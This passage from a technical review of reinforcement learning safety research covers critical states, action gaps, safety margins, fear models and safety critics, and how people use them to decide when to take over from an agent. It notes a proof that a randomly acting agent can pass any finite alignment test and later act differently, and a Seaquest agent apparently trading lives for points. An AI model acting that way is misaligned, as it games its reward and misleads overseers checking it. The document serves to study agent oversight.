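where s_final is the goal state. They average this score over every step of a run and use it to rank whole runs collected throughout training. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the five highest-ranked runs earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The five runs with the largest average gap earned 117 and all continued until the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm, the improvement was much smaller, from 70 steps to 68.8.

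Clifford and colleagues then checked the top-ranked run in each task by forbidding the agent's original action at one state after another and letting it continue from there. The alternative runs were all worse than the original when it was selected using the combined score, but some were better when it was selected using the gap alone.

The combined score works well for finding successful runs but less well for finding risky states. If a lander will crash unless it fires its engine immediately, its gap is large, but its V may be near zero if success and failure are about equally likely, which would put the score near zero too. The ratio is also misleading in Acrobot, where the agent loses one point for each step before the goal. An accurate V there is most negative far from the goal, so the ratio increases with distance from the goal when it should decrease. Clifford and colleagues add that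 their ranking explains less when all the runs come from a fully trained agent, because most of those runs are almost equally good.

### Critical states as a check on the agent

Amir and Amir regard a weak agent's poor judgement of importance as a limitation, but Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, treat it as useful information. They want a person to be able to decide whether to use a robot and when to take over from it. Nobody can check what a neural network would do in every state, but in most states the choice of action hardly matters. Huang and colleagues therefore show people the states that the robot treats as critical and what it does in them. If those states make no sense to someone who knows the task, that person has a reason not to trust the robot.

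They give two definitions of a critical state. The first uses the policy, and counts a state as critical if the entropy of the action probabilities is below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. With two actions and natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if both are equally likely, 0.20 if the policy picks one of them 95 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Under the second definition, which uses the critic, a state is critical if its highest Q-value exceeds its mean Q-value by more than t.

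The entropy definition only works if the policy acts randomly when little is at stake, and an ordinary agent has no reason to do so. In the field from the earlier examples, where the two actions are worth 10 and 9, an agent that maximises its return always takes the better one. It does the same on the bridge, where the actions are worth 10 and −10. Entropy is 0 in both places, so both count as critical. Huang and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the agent for randomness during training. The agent maximises

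E[Σ γᵗ (Rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)))],

where α sets how much the entropy is worth compared with the ordinary reward Rₜ.

In a single decision with fixed Q-values, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If α is 2, the agent takes the better action about 62 per cent of the time in the field and more than 99.99 per cent of the time on the bridge. On the ice and the slope, both actions are worth the same, so the agent picks each with equal probability and neither place counts as critical.

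Huang and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic, which uses this entropy bonus and learns both a policy and a critic, so they could apply both definitions. They found the value-based one more reliable, though they give no figures for the comparison. They explain that a policy can earn the entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment, such as the way a simulator clips actions that are out of range. Suppose a simulator treats every steering command above 1 as exactly 1. A policy that needs to turn as sharply as possible can then spread its commands over many values above 1, which all have the same effect. The policy appears undecided even though it always makes the same turn. Researchers also disagree about how well entropy indicates the stakes when an agent has no such quirks to exploit.

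Even with a suitable threshold, an agent may have thousands of critical states, many of them nearly identical. Huang and colleagues ran each of their driving policies for 10,000 timesteps and kept the 10 per cent of states with the largest gaps. They grouped these 1,000 states into ten clusters, measuring similarity by the output of the policy network's last hidden layer. Users saw what the policy did in the most critical state of each cluster.

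### Two user studies

The first study used the video game Pong to test how people react to different errors in a set of critical states. The researchers built each set by hand so that it contained at most one kind of error. They divided 72 participants among six conditions. One group saw a correct set, and another saw a set with a critical state missing. Two groups saw sets that wrongly included a non-critical state, and the error was more obvious in one set than in the other. A fifth group saw the policy take the wrong action in a critical state, and the last group was told only that the policy wins 95 per cent of its games. All participants then said whether they would take control in each of six game situations, two of which people generally considered critical.

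Participants who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it, and were more likely to think it needed help (p < 0.0001 for all three). Missing and spurious states did not significantly lower these ratings. People who saw them took control somewhat more often in the two critical situations, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). Almost half of the participants who saw the correct set still chose to take control in a critical situation much like one they had seen the policy handle well.

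The second study used critical states from trained policies. Huang and colleagues trained one policy to steer a car past slower traffic for 10,000 iterations, and another for only 3,000. The first crashed once every 700 timesteps and the second once every 640. Some of these crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. The crash rates are too similar to help much in choosing between the policies, but the less-trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Its critical states showed simpler traffic on average, and two of the ten were spurious.

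The 60 participants each saw both policies in one of three ways: in their critical states, in randomly selected states, or on a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of traffic situations, seven of which were critical. The difference between their ratings for the two policies depended significantly on how they had seen them (p = 0.005). Participants who had seen the critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups' ratings did not differ significantly between the policies.

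Participants who had seen the critical states tended to say they trusted the better policy more, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did agree significantly more with the better policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01).

The study therefore provides some evidence that critical states help people decide when to intervene, but it compared only two policies. People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take control of either policy. This may be an improvement for the better policy, but it is harder to defend for the worse one, which was known to fail in at least two of the situations participants were asked about.

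### Missing and spurious critical states

A state is missing from the agent's set of critical states if a knowledgeable person considers it critical but the agent doesn't treat it that way. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that does not treat stopping at a red light as critical. The car may still stop, but its value estimates don't show that driving on would be much worse. They advise the user to take over in such a state. If the user and the agent both treat a state as critical, and the user has seen the agent act correctly in similar states, the user should leave it in control.

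A spurious critical state is the opposite error, as when a car treats slowing down as urgent even though there is plenty of space ahead. Huang and colleagues regard this as less serious than a missing critical state, but they think both errors suggest the agent has failed to learn something fundamental about the task.

A state the user expects to see may also be missing because the agent is good at recovering from mistakes there. A state may look spurious because the reward includes things the user hasn't thought of. Huang and colleagues' driving reward, for example, penalises sharp steering and being off-centre in the lane, so the gap can be large even when there is no risk of a collision. The user sees only ten states, so the car may treat red lights as critical even if none of the ten shows one. A more critical state from the same cluster may have been shown instead. Huang and colleagues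 acknowledge that users have to work out from a few examples which other states the agent treats as critical.

They leave open what to do about a policy that performs very well in training but treats the wrong states as critical. They suspect people shouldn't trust it, because it will probably fail in some states outside its training. For example, the robot that avoids white lines might go over an edge that has no line.

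However, the policy may be sound even if the critic's estimated gaps between action values are wrong, because the critic may identify the best action while misjudging actions the policy never takes. Such errors can arise in agents like Huber and colleagues', which neglected some of their nine actions. Researchers could test whether sensible critical states indicate a sounder policy by taking policies that perform equally well in training, some with such states and some without, and comparing how often they fail in unfamiliar situations.

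### The reward-scale objection

Comparing an agent's critical states with a person's assumes that both measure the stakes on the same scale. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) argue in *Value Alignment Verification* that the scales usually differ, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy and the gaps between their Q-values can be of any size. Suppose the gap is 1 in a field and 20 on a bridge. If a designer multiplies every reward by 100, the best action in each state stays the same, but the gaps become 100 and 2,000. A threshold of 10 would pick out only the bridge for the original agent but both places for the new one, although the two agents behave identically. The tester would have to tune separate thresholds for the agent and itself, which Brown and colleagues consider impractical.

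Selecting the top 10 per cent of states, as Huang and colleagues did in their driving study, solves part of the problem, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. But other changes to the reward can alter the ranking without altering the policy. Suppose a designer makes the penalty for falling off the bridge so small that the wrong action is worth 9.9. The agent still crosses safely, because the right action is worth 10, but the gap on the bridge is now 0.1, smaller than the gap in the field. The lower ranking is in a sense correct, since a fall hardly affects that agent's reward. But a fall would matter a great deal to the bridge's owner, who could not detect the smaller penalty by watching the agent cross.

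Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the tester's values. The tester computes critical states from its own reward function and threshold, then checks which action the agent would take in each one. The agent passes if all of these actions are optimal under the tester's reward function. The test doesn't require access to the agent's Q-values or reward function, so it can be used even if the agent has no critic.

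Brown and colleagues' method can test whether an agent acts correctly in high-stakes states, but not whether it treats those states as critical. The robot that turns away from white lines would pass at every marked edge of its platform. Testers still need an agent's value estimates or internal activations to find out whether it registers the stakes.

The method can also be inefficient. In a small island grid world, where the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, many of the questions tested the same thing. Brown and colleagues also tried the method on random grids, using 50 misaligned agents that they created by sampling different reward functions. Larger grids required more questions, even when the reward function was no more complex. Lowering the threshold caught more of the misaligned agents but required many more questions. A method that chose questions for what the answers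 would reveal about the agent's reward needed fewer questions and was almost always right.

Brown and colleagues also prove that no finite number of such questions can guarantee that an agent is aligned if the tester knows nothing about its policy except the actions it gives as answers. An agent that chooses at random may give the right answer every time it is asked, then act differently the next time it is in the same state.

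## How closely do those estimates match what is really at stake?

A critic's action gap shows where the agent expects a wrong action to lose a lot of reward. To test that expectation, a researcher can make a simulated agent act badly for a few steps and measure how much reward it loses. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measure and used it to calibrate faster signals such as the action gap. In their view, nobody knew how often the faster signals were wrong, and an operator couldn't tell from a gap of, say, 3 how much damage to expect.

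### True criticality

True criticality is the fall in expected return when random actions replace the agent's next n actions. If π′(t,n) is the agent's policy π with its actions randomised for n steps from time t, then

c(t,n;π) = E_π[R] − E_π′(t,n)[R],

where R is the discounted return from time t onwards. Each random action has an equal chance of being any of the available ones, including the one the agent would have chosen. After n steps the agent regains control, so mistakes that it can fully correct cost nothing.

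An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of actions. With six actions and n = 16, there are almost three trillion. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate true criticality from a sample:

1. Run the agent to time t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent continue undisturbed, and record its return.
3. Reload the saved state, take n random actions, hand control back to the agent, and record the return again.
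4. Repeat step 3 with new random actions, and subtract the average disturbed return from the undisturbed one.

Each estimate came from at least ten disturbed runs, with more added until the margin of error was 0.2 or less at 95 per cent confidence. The estimates cover rewards over 459 steps, because with a discount factor of 0.99 all later rewards carry only about 1 per cent of the total weight. If the environment is random, the undisturbed run also needs repeating. If the simulator can't save its state, the researcher can replay the same actions from the start of the episode, but only in a deterministic environment. The method therefore fails if the environment is random and its state can't be saved, as is usual outside a simulator.

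When n is 1, true criticality has a simple relationship to the action values. The undisturbed return averages V(s). One random action followed by the normal policy yields the mean of the action values, so

c(t,1;π) = V(s) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s,a).

If the policy picks the best action, V(s) equals max Q(s,a), and true criticality is the highest Q-value minus the mean. Huang and colleagues used this gap to select critical states. On the bridge, where one action is worth 10 and the other −10, the gap is 10 − 0 = 10. A critic with exact Q-values would also give 10, so if a critic gives only 4, the missing 6 must come from errors in its estimates.

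The action gap can't replace true criticality for longer lapses. Suppose a robot is two steps from the edge of a platform, with plenty of room on the other side. It can step towards the edge or away from it, and under its policy it always steps away. Success is worth 10, a fall is worth −10, and nothing is discounted. The robot can recover from one step towards the edge by walking back, so both the action gap and true criticality at n = 1 are zero. With two random steps, the robot falls one time in four, and its expected loss is 0.25 × 20 = 5. The loss is still 5 with three random steps and rises to 7.5 with four.

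### From a quick signal to a safety margin

Replaying the future many times is too slow for an agent that has to act now, so Grushin and colleagues use a proxy criticality that a computer can calculate almost instantly from what the agent has observed so far. They tested agents trained with two methods, APE-X and A3C. APE-X learns Q-values, and its proxy is the highest Q-value minus the lowest. A3C trains a policy alongside a critic, and its proxy is the logarithm of the policy's highest action probability minus the logarithm of its lowest.

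Neither proxy would equal true criticality even if the network were perfect. In the earlier example with ten actions, the highest Q-value minus the lowest was the same on the open road and the narrow ledge, although a random action reduced the expected reward nine times as much on the ledge. A proxy only has to increase roughly as true criticality increases, because Grushin and colleagues then measure how the two are related.

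Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each combination of agent and game, and selected one moment from each game. They chose half of these moments at random. Because most moments in a game have a low proxy value, they chose the other half to cover the range of values evenly. Earlier tests of such signals had usually injected bad actions only where the signal was high, which reveals false alarms but not moments when the signal is low and the danger is real. At each selected moment, Grushin's team recorded the proxy and estimated true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. This took about a week on one desktop computer for two games and two agents.

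For each proxy value p and each n, they then estimated the 95th percentile of true criticality, b(p,n). About 95 per cent of moments with that proxy value have a true criticality no higher than b(p,n). The user chooses a tolerance ζ, the largest acceptable loss, and the estimated safety margin is

the largest n for which b(p,n′) ≤ ζ at every tested n′ up to n.

Suppose the percentiles for a proxy value of 3 are 0.2 for one random action, 0.4 for two and 0.9 for four. With a tolerance of 0.5, the safety margin is two random actions. Three might also stay within the tolerance, but the researchers didn't measure that case. Once they have built a table of such margins, a monitoring program can look one up at every step.

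The 95th percentile makes the method usable with a noisy proxy. If critical moments sometimes have low proxy values, the percentile rises and the margin shrinks. Grushin and colleagues also prevent the percentile from falling as the proxy rises, which can only make the margins smaller. But if the proxy misses critical moments often enough, the margins become so small that safe situations look dangerous too.

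The tolerance applies to the average loss, so a single run can turn out much worse. For the robot two steps from the edge, a tolerance of 6 gives a true safety margin of 3, because the average loss from three random steps is 5. But one in four of those runs ends in a fall, with a loss of 20. Real mistakes may also be less varied than random ones. A faulty sensor could make the robot take two steps in a row towards the edge and fall, even though its safety margin is three steps.

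### Tests on Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games: Pong, in which the player returns a ball with a paddle, and Beamrider, in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. They first checked whether the 95th percentile held for new moments. They fitted the curves to 800 of the 1,000 moments, after removing the 5 per cent with the highest proxy values, and tested them on the other 200. True criticality stayed within the limit in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the game, the agent and n, so on average the curves performed close to the intended 95 per cent. However, they never selected any of the last 32 steps of a game, so they didn't check the 95 per cent figure just before a game ended.

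The Pong agents played almost perfectly, with average scores between 20 and 21 out of a possible 21. The A3C agent's network still appeared to underrate critical situations with proxy values between 4 and 8. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent estimates the stakes accurately.

For the APE-X agent in Pong, 16 random actions sometimes did more damage than 32. Grushin and colleagues found that the random actions could leave the agent playing badly after it regained control, so that it lost a second point, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 than after 32. True criticality therefore depends on how well the policy recovers from unfamiliar positions as well as on the layout of the game.

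In Beamrider, both agents had only intermediate skill, so the researchers could study how they lost. For the A3C agent, one random action had little effect unless the proxy was above 5, but 16 random actions did noticeable damage even when the proxy was as low as 1. The researchers recorded safety margins shortly before the ship was destroyed in 100 games. The table gives the average margins, measured in random actions.

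| Agent | Tolerated loss | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |

Four steps before destruction, the A3C agent's margins were already well below average, while the APE-X agent's were still close to average. The APE-X agent's margins fell only in the last two steps, which leaves very little time for anyone to react.

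Grushin and colleagues report that 47 per cent of the A3C agent's losses fell within the lowest 5 per cent of its safety margins, meaning that the proxy one step before destruction was among the highest 5 per cent of all proxy values. With an uninformative proxy, the figure would have been about 5 per cent. The figure for APE-X was 22 per cent, which is more relevant to value estimates because the A3C proxy came from action probabilities. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5 per cent of the A3C agent's decisions could prevent roughly half of its errors. They did not test this with a human supervisor, and one step before destruction may be too late to save the ship.

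### When the policy is bad

True criticality compares random actions with what the agent would have done, so it can be low in a situation where a great deal is at stake. Suppose an agent always steps off the bridge. Its V there is −10, while a random action is worth 0 on average, so true criticality at n = 1 is −10 − 0 = −10. The measure ranks the bridge below an empty field because acting randomly there would be better than what the agent does.

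True criticality can also be close to zero just before the ship is destroyed in Beamrider. If the agent's own actions are leading to the loss, replacing them with random ones reduces its reward very little. The same is true if the ship is already doomed, like the agent on the slope. A human supervisor could help in the first case but not in the second, and true criticality alone doesn't distinguish them.

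A proxy can give the right warning here because it doesn't come from the replay. The network may have learned that the choice of action matters from similar situations that it handled well. The proxy then stays high even when the network picks the wrong action. Grushin and colleagues expected this, and the falling margins before destruction fit their explanation. Such a warning would be useful to a supervisor, but it counts as a false alarm under the definition of true criticality. The team lists a better definition as future work.

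One alternative is to compare random actions with the best possible policy. The bridge would then score 10 however badly the agent played. But this requires an optimal or nearly optimal policy, which may be impossible to find in a complex environment. Another alternative is to replace the agent's action with the one it rates worst. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) explain in their shorter paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, that they chose random actions because a policy's ratings may not reflect its failings. If the action rated worst were harmless, the test would underestimate the stakes.

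### Other ways to measure the stakes

Some methods don't need access to the agent's value estimates. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues collect many complete episodes and train a separate model to predict each episode's final reward. A recurrent neural network summarises the steps, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process captures similarities between steps and between episodes. The last stage is a weighted sum whose weights show how much each time step contributes to the prediction. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so they identify time steps that tend to matter across many games.

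To check the results, Guo and colleagues found the 30 time steps most often rated important across 2,000 games the agent had won, then made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. Its win rate in Pong fell by about 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the best alternative method they tested. But in a simulated contest between a runner and a blocker, it fell by 35 points, compared with 34 for the best alternative.

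A step can predict the result without influencing it. In one Pong game that the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. By then the paddle may already have been too far away to reach it, in which case the decisive mistake came earlier. The intervention test can expose such errors, because taking random actions won't change the result once the point is lost.

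*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to decide, at each step, whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. This mask network must randomise at least a set share of the actions while changing the agent's expected total reward as little as possible. The critical states are those where it usually keeps the agent's action. In Pong, it randomises actions while the ball is flying away and keeps the agent's actions as the ball approaches. Across ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the original agents' by an average of 5.17 per cent.

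Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE, V and the action gap, which is the highest Q-value minus the mean. They replayed games up to the steps that each method rated most important, then made the agent act randomly there. StateMask's choices scored highest on their measure of fidelity in every game. In a second test, they attacked the agent at 10 per cent of the steps in each game. In Pong, this lowered the win rate by 85 percentage points when StateMask chose the steps, 63 when EDGE did, 36 when the action gap did and 0.4 when V did. In the strategy game StarCraft II, V did better than the action gap, with attacks lowering the win rate by 77 points for V, 72 for the action gap and 83 for StateMask.

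StateMask has some advantage in these tests because it is already trained to find where random actions do harm. The tests also concentrate on the states that each method rates highly, so they reveal little about critical states that it rates too low. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that gains and losses within an episode can cancel out. If one random action loses a point and another happens to win one, the total reward doesn't change, and nothing trains the mask network to treat either state as critical.

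StateMask helps with bad policies because it tries to minimise the size of any change in reward, whether a gain or a loss. For the agent that always steps off the bridge, a random action raises the expected return by 10 or more, so the mask network should leave the agent's action alone and the bridge counts as critical. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later simplified the training. Its mask network maximises the agent's reward and earns a bonus whenever it randomises an action. On this bridge, randomising brings both a higher reward and the bonus, so the simplified network would treat the state as unimportant.

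The simplification assumes that random actions do no better, on average, than the policy in any state. The paper justifies this by arguing that a trained policy performs much better than an untrained one. That is plausible for a whole game, but a policy can win most of its games and still reliably choose badly in a few states. In the paper's experiments, the simplified method matched StateMask's accuracy and trained faster. But in the StateMask team's experiments, their design gave more faithful results for poorly trained policies than one that simply maximises reward.

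Random actions can also be the wrong test for a robot whose typical errors are tiny. Ciftci and colleagues designed SCRIM, a worst-case measure for such robots that uses small disturbances instead. It needs reliable values only for actions close to those the robot normally takes.

Ciftci and colleagues studied robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations, so their results may not carry over to agents trained on reward. When they used the highest Q-value minus the mean, instead of SCRIM, to choose which demonstrated states a robot practised most, average success in four simulated tasks was 46 per cent. This was well below SCRIM's result and slightly below the result of treating all states equally. On a real robot arm, practice guided by SCRIM raised success from 56 to 76 per cent at stacking cubes and from 56 to 88 per cent at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each of these real-robot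 figures comes from only 25 attempts.

Better training results are indirect evidence that SCRIM finds the states where small errors matter. The score comes from another critic, which can also be wrong. A more direct check would be to apply the small disturbances in a simulator and count the failures, much as Grushin and colleagues do with random actions.

### Where the errors come from

Value estimates can be too high because an agent picks the highest of several noisy numbers. On the ice, both actions are worth 8. Suppose the critic's estimate for each one is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The higher of the two estimates is then 10 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, which averages 9. The state's estimated value is therefore 1 too high on average, even though the errors for each action average zero. The noise also creates an action gap, because the highest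 estimate minus the mean averages 1 when the true gap is zero.

In Q-learning, the highest estimate in one state helps set the target for the state before it, so an overestimate can spread backwards through an episode. A common precaution is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Ciftci and colleagues do this in SCRIM, where a higher value means a worse outcome, so the precaution limits how much the critic overestimates the damage.

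Overestimation distorts the action gap only when the errors differ between actions. If a critic rates every action in a state 5 points too high, V is wrong but the gap is right. Errors often differ when the agent avoids some actions. If the critic values stepping off the bridge at 6 instead of −10, the highest value minus the mean falls from 10 to 2. The agent still crosses safely, so it never collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

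Hazards the agent never met in training cause larger errors. In the earlier driving example, braking was worth 96 and holding speed −80, and V was about 87. Suppose the critic learned these values on dry roads, and the car now meets black ice that its sensors can't detect. Braking now leads to a collision half the time, so its true value is 0, and the true V is about −4. The critic's estimate of V is still 87, and its estimate of the gap between the two actions is still 176, when the true gap is 80. The critic greatly underestimates the danger but overestimates the criticality, so someone who looked only at the gap might mistake its estimates for cautious ones.

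Calibration can't remove this kind of error. If a table of safety margins were built from data on dry roads, its 95 per cent figure would not apply on ice. Grushin and colleagues leave for future work the question of how accurate their margins remain when an agent moves from a simulator to the real world.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, consider states that the agent did not know existed. Their example is a spacecraft that has explored only its home planet and then leaves it. The agent's value functions cover only the states it knows about, so they have no entry for the new one. Zhu and colleagues give the new state the average value of all known states, because the agent has no information about it. The agent then adjusts this value through experience.

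An agent that knew only the field, the bridge, the ice and the slope would give any new state a starting V of (10 + 10 + 8 − 10)/4 = 4.5, whether it was a meadow or the edge of a cliff. Averaging can also hide criticality. If going left is fatal on one known bridge and going right is fatal on another, the value of each action averages 0 across the two. An agent that knew only these bridges would start with an action gap of zero on a third bridge.

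Zhu and colleagues deliberately make the starting value optimistic, because their learning method needs starting estimates at least as high as the true values. They assume that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state, and prove that the total reward lost during learning then grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the agent returns to the same starting state for each of many episodes, so it gives no guarantee against a first visit that destroys the spacecraft.

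An agent with a table of values can at least detect a missing entry, but a neural network produces a value for any input. That value alone doesn't indicate whether the network was trained on a similar state.

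## Can an agent be trained to estimate danger separately from reward?

An ordinary critic gives one number for each state or action, and that number averages harm with gain. On the ice from the earlier examples, the agent succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise fails, while on a sheltered path it always collects a return of 8. V is 8 in both places even if the critic makes no errors, so the critic would have to learn a different quantity to reflect the difference in risk.

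Researchers have trained agents to predict whether a catastrophe is near, how likely failure is, how many steps away it is, or how the possible returns are distributed. How an agent uses the prediction matters as much as the prediction itself.

### Intrinsic fear

A large penalty for catastrophes often fails because the agent stops training on examples of them. A deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values (Q-values), usually trains on a store of recent experience. As the agent improves, it has fewer accidents, and the old ones drop out of the store. Without those examples, the Q-values near the hazard don't stay low, so the agent drifts back towards it.

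*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) demonstrated this with a toy game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by about 0.01 per turn, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it passes either end, it falls off and the episode ends. A DQN soon learns to turn back before the edge. But with further training, it starts moving right every turn, and the player falls off again.

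Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the states within that radius go into a danger store, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe store. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so old accidents keep their influence. The fear model's output F then lowers the target towards which the DQN adjusts Q(s,a):

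y = r + max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and λ sets the weight of fear. (The paper leaves out the discount factor here.) In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so a fear of 0.5 lowered the target by 20. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, brought no improvement.

The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to escape. In Cart-Pole, where a cart must balance a pole, a short radius worked on some runs and failed on others. On the failed runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. On the successful runs, it often produced intermediate values of 0.1 to 0.5. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

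They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It increased the reward in all three and reduced deaths in Asteroids. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agent died about as often with intrinsic fear as without it. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent found a way to trade lives for points. The training target allows this because a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty.

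Lipton and colleagues prove that training an agent with a fear penalty reduces its average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely visits danger states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy visits danger states with probability at most ε, the agent loses at most λε in average reward, where λ is the weight on the fear penalty. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.005 per step. A robot that has to cross a narrow bridge on every trip could have a much larger ε, and the guarantee would then allow a much larger loss.

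F is also not a literal probability, although the paper describes it as one. Suppose that 1 per cent of all states are followed by a catastrophe, and that the floor is wet in 10 per cent of these dangerous states and 1 per cent of the safe ones. A wet floor then precedes a catastrophe about 9 per cent of the time, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states would estimate 91 per cent. That estimate is good enough for a penalty, but a supervisor who read it as a probability would greatly overestimate the danger.

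After training, the agent chooses actions by its Q-values alone, and these again combine reward and fear in one number. In *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moazami and Doerschuk (2020) instead have the agent predict where each action would lead and take the one with the lowest estimated danger. They score the last few states before an episode ends as γ^(T−t), where t is the current step and T is the final step, and all earlier states as 0. With γ = 0.9, the score is 0.9 one step before the end and 0.59 five steps before. Their agent learned Cart-Pole in fewer steps than the standard methods they compared it with, but the only goal in that task is to keep the pole upright. A delivery robot that followed the same rule would probably never leave its charging station, because the rule ignores the reward for making deliveries.

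### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates the probability or cost of failure, and the agent keeps this estimate separate from the ordinary Q-values when it acts. Geibel and Wysotzki proved that the probability of failure is itself a value function, so the safety critic can learn it from experience much as the ordinary critic learns the return. As *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) summarises the method, the agent checks each action its policy proposes and draws another if the estimated chance of failure is too high.

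The car behind a braking vehicle has a collision probability of 0.02 if it brakes and 0.90 if it holds its speed. If the limit is 0.1, the agent rejects every proposal to hold its speed, however large the reward for arriving early. On the slope, where both actions fail, neither passes the check, so the designer needs to provide a fallback. The 2021 paper offers a related method for states where escape is still possible. Its agent stores actions that previously got it out of danger, groups them by similarity, and reuses the best match.

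Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to err towards overestimating danger. They proved an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration, and reported far fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with competitive performance. But when Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks, it was safer but overcautious and performed worse.

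The conservative critic also makes the agent's danger estimates harder to interpret. If the true chance of failure is 0.05 and the critic outputs 0.15, the agent behaves cautiously, which may be what the designer wants. But an observer who reads 0.15 as the agent's estimate of danger will be misled, because that number includes added caution.

### Predicting how many steps remain

A probability of failure doesn't indicate when the failure would happen. A robot with a 20 per cent chance of hitting a pillar in the next two steps should steer now, while the same chance spread over forty steps leaves time to look for a better route. Mani and colleagues' method, Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), therefore predicts a distribution over the number of steps to an unsafe state.

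After each episode, the training program labels every state with the number of actions the agent took before it reached an unsafe state. If it never reached one, the label is the longest distance the model covers, called the safety horizon. A network learns to predict the labels by minimising

L = −log P(t | s),

where t is the recorded label of state s and P(t | s) is the probability that the network gave it. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave only 0.05. In the main experiments the horizon was 40 or 80 steps, divided into bins of four.

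The policy receives the predicted distribution as an extra input, next to its usual observations. The agent learns how to use this input from its rewards and whatever safety constraints the underlying algorithm imposes, without a fixed rule to avoid states with short distances. Mani and colleagues added SRPL to several such algorithms. The table gives average results for two of them, CPO and CRPO, on a simulated car in traffic and a simulated hand that has to turn a pen without dropping it.

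| Algorithm | Pen: return | Pen: drops during training | Car: success rate | Car: collision cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 6,667 | 0.09 | 2,715 |
| CPO with SRPL | 7,176 | 4,797 | 0.47 | 1,997 |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 5,752 | 0.22 | 2,966 |
| CRPO with SRPL | 8,800 | 4,626 | 0.53 | 2,889 |

SRPL improved every figure, but the results varied a lot between runs. The success rate of 0.47, for instance, has a standard deviation of 0.34. For CRPO in traffic, success more than doubled while the collision cost hardly changed, so the agent mostly became more capable.

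Mani and colleagues also tested whether the learned distances were useful on a new task. They trained the distance model on a button-pressing task, froze it, and gave it to an agent learning to navigate to a goal. The agent learned faster than one without the model. This is some of the better evidence that an agent can learn about hazards separately from a particular reward. But a distance model trained from scratch on the navigation task led to better final performance, because the hazards were distributed differently in the two tasks.

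SRPL's labels come from the agent's recent policies as well as its current one, so it doesn't estimate danger exactly as defined earlier. An agent that has just learned to brake in time is still trained on distances recorded when it braked late. Mani and colleagues accept this because the older data covers more of the environment, and they discard the oldest experience as training goes on. When they used only data from the current policy, the distances still helped, but less. Replacing the distances with a single estimated likelihood of failure didn't help, probably because CPO already learns one.

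Failures beyond the horizon are a harder problem. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track can't avoid failing, but SRPL represents its state as low-risk because the end is many steps away. Dead ends where the agent can wander for a long time have the same effect.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional methods keep the return as the thing to be predicted but learn how it varies. For each action, the network gives a set of quantiles instead of a single Q-value. The 10 per cent quantile, for example, is the level that the return falls below one time in ten. To learn the quantile at level τ, the network minimises

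ρ_τ(m) = |τ − 1[m < 0]| × |m|,

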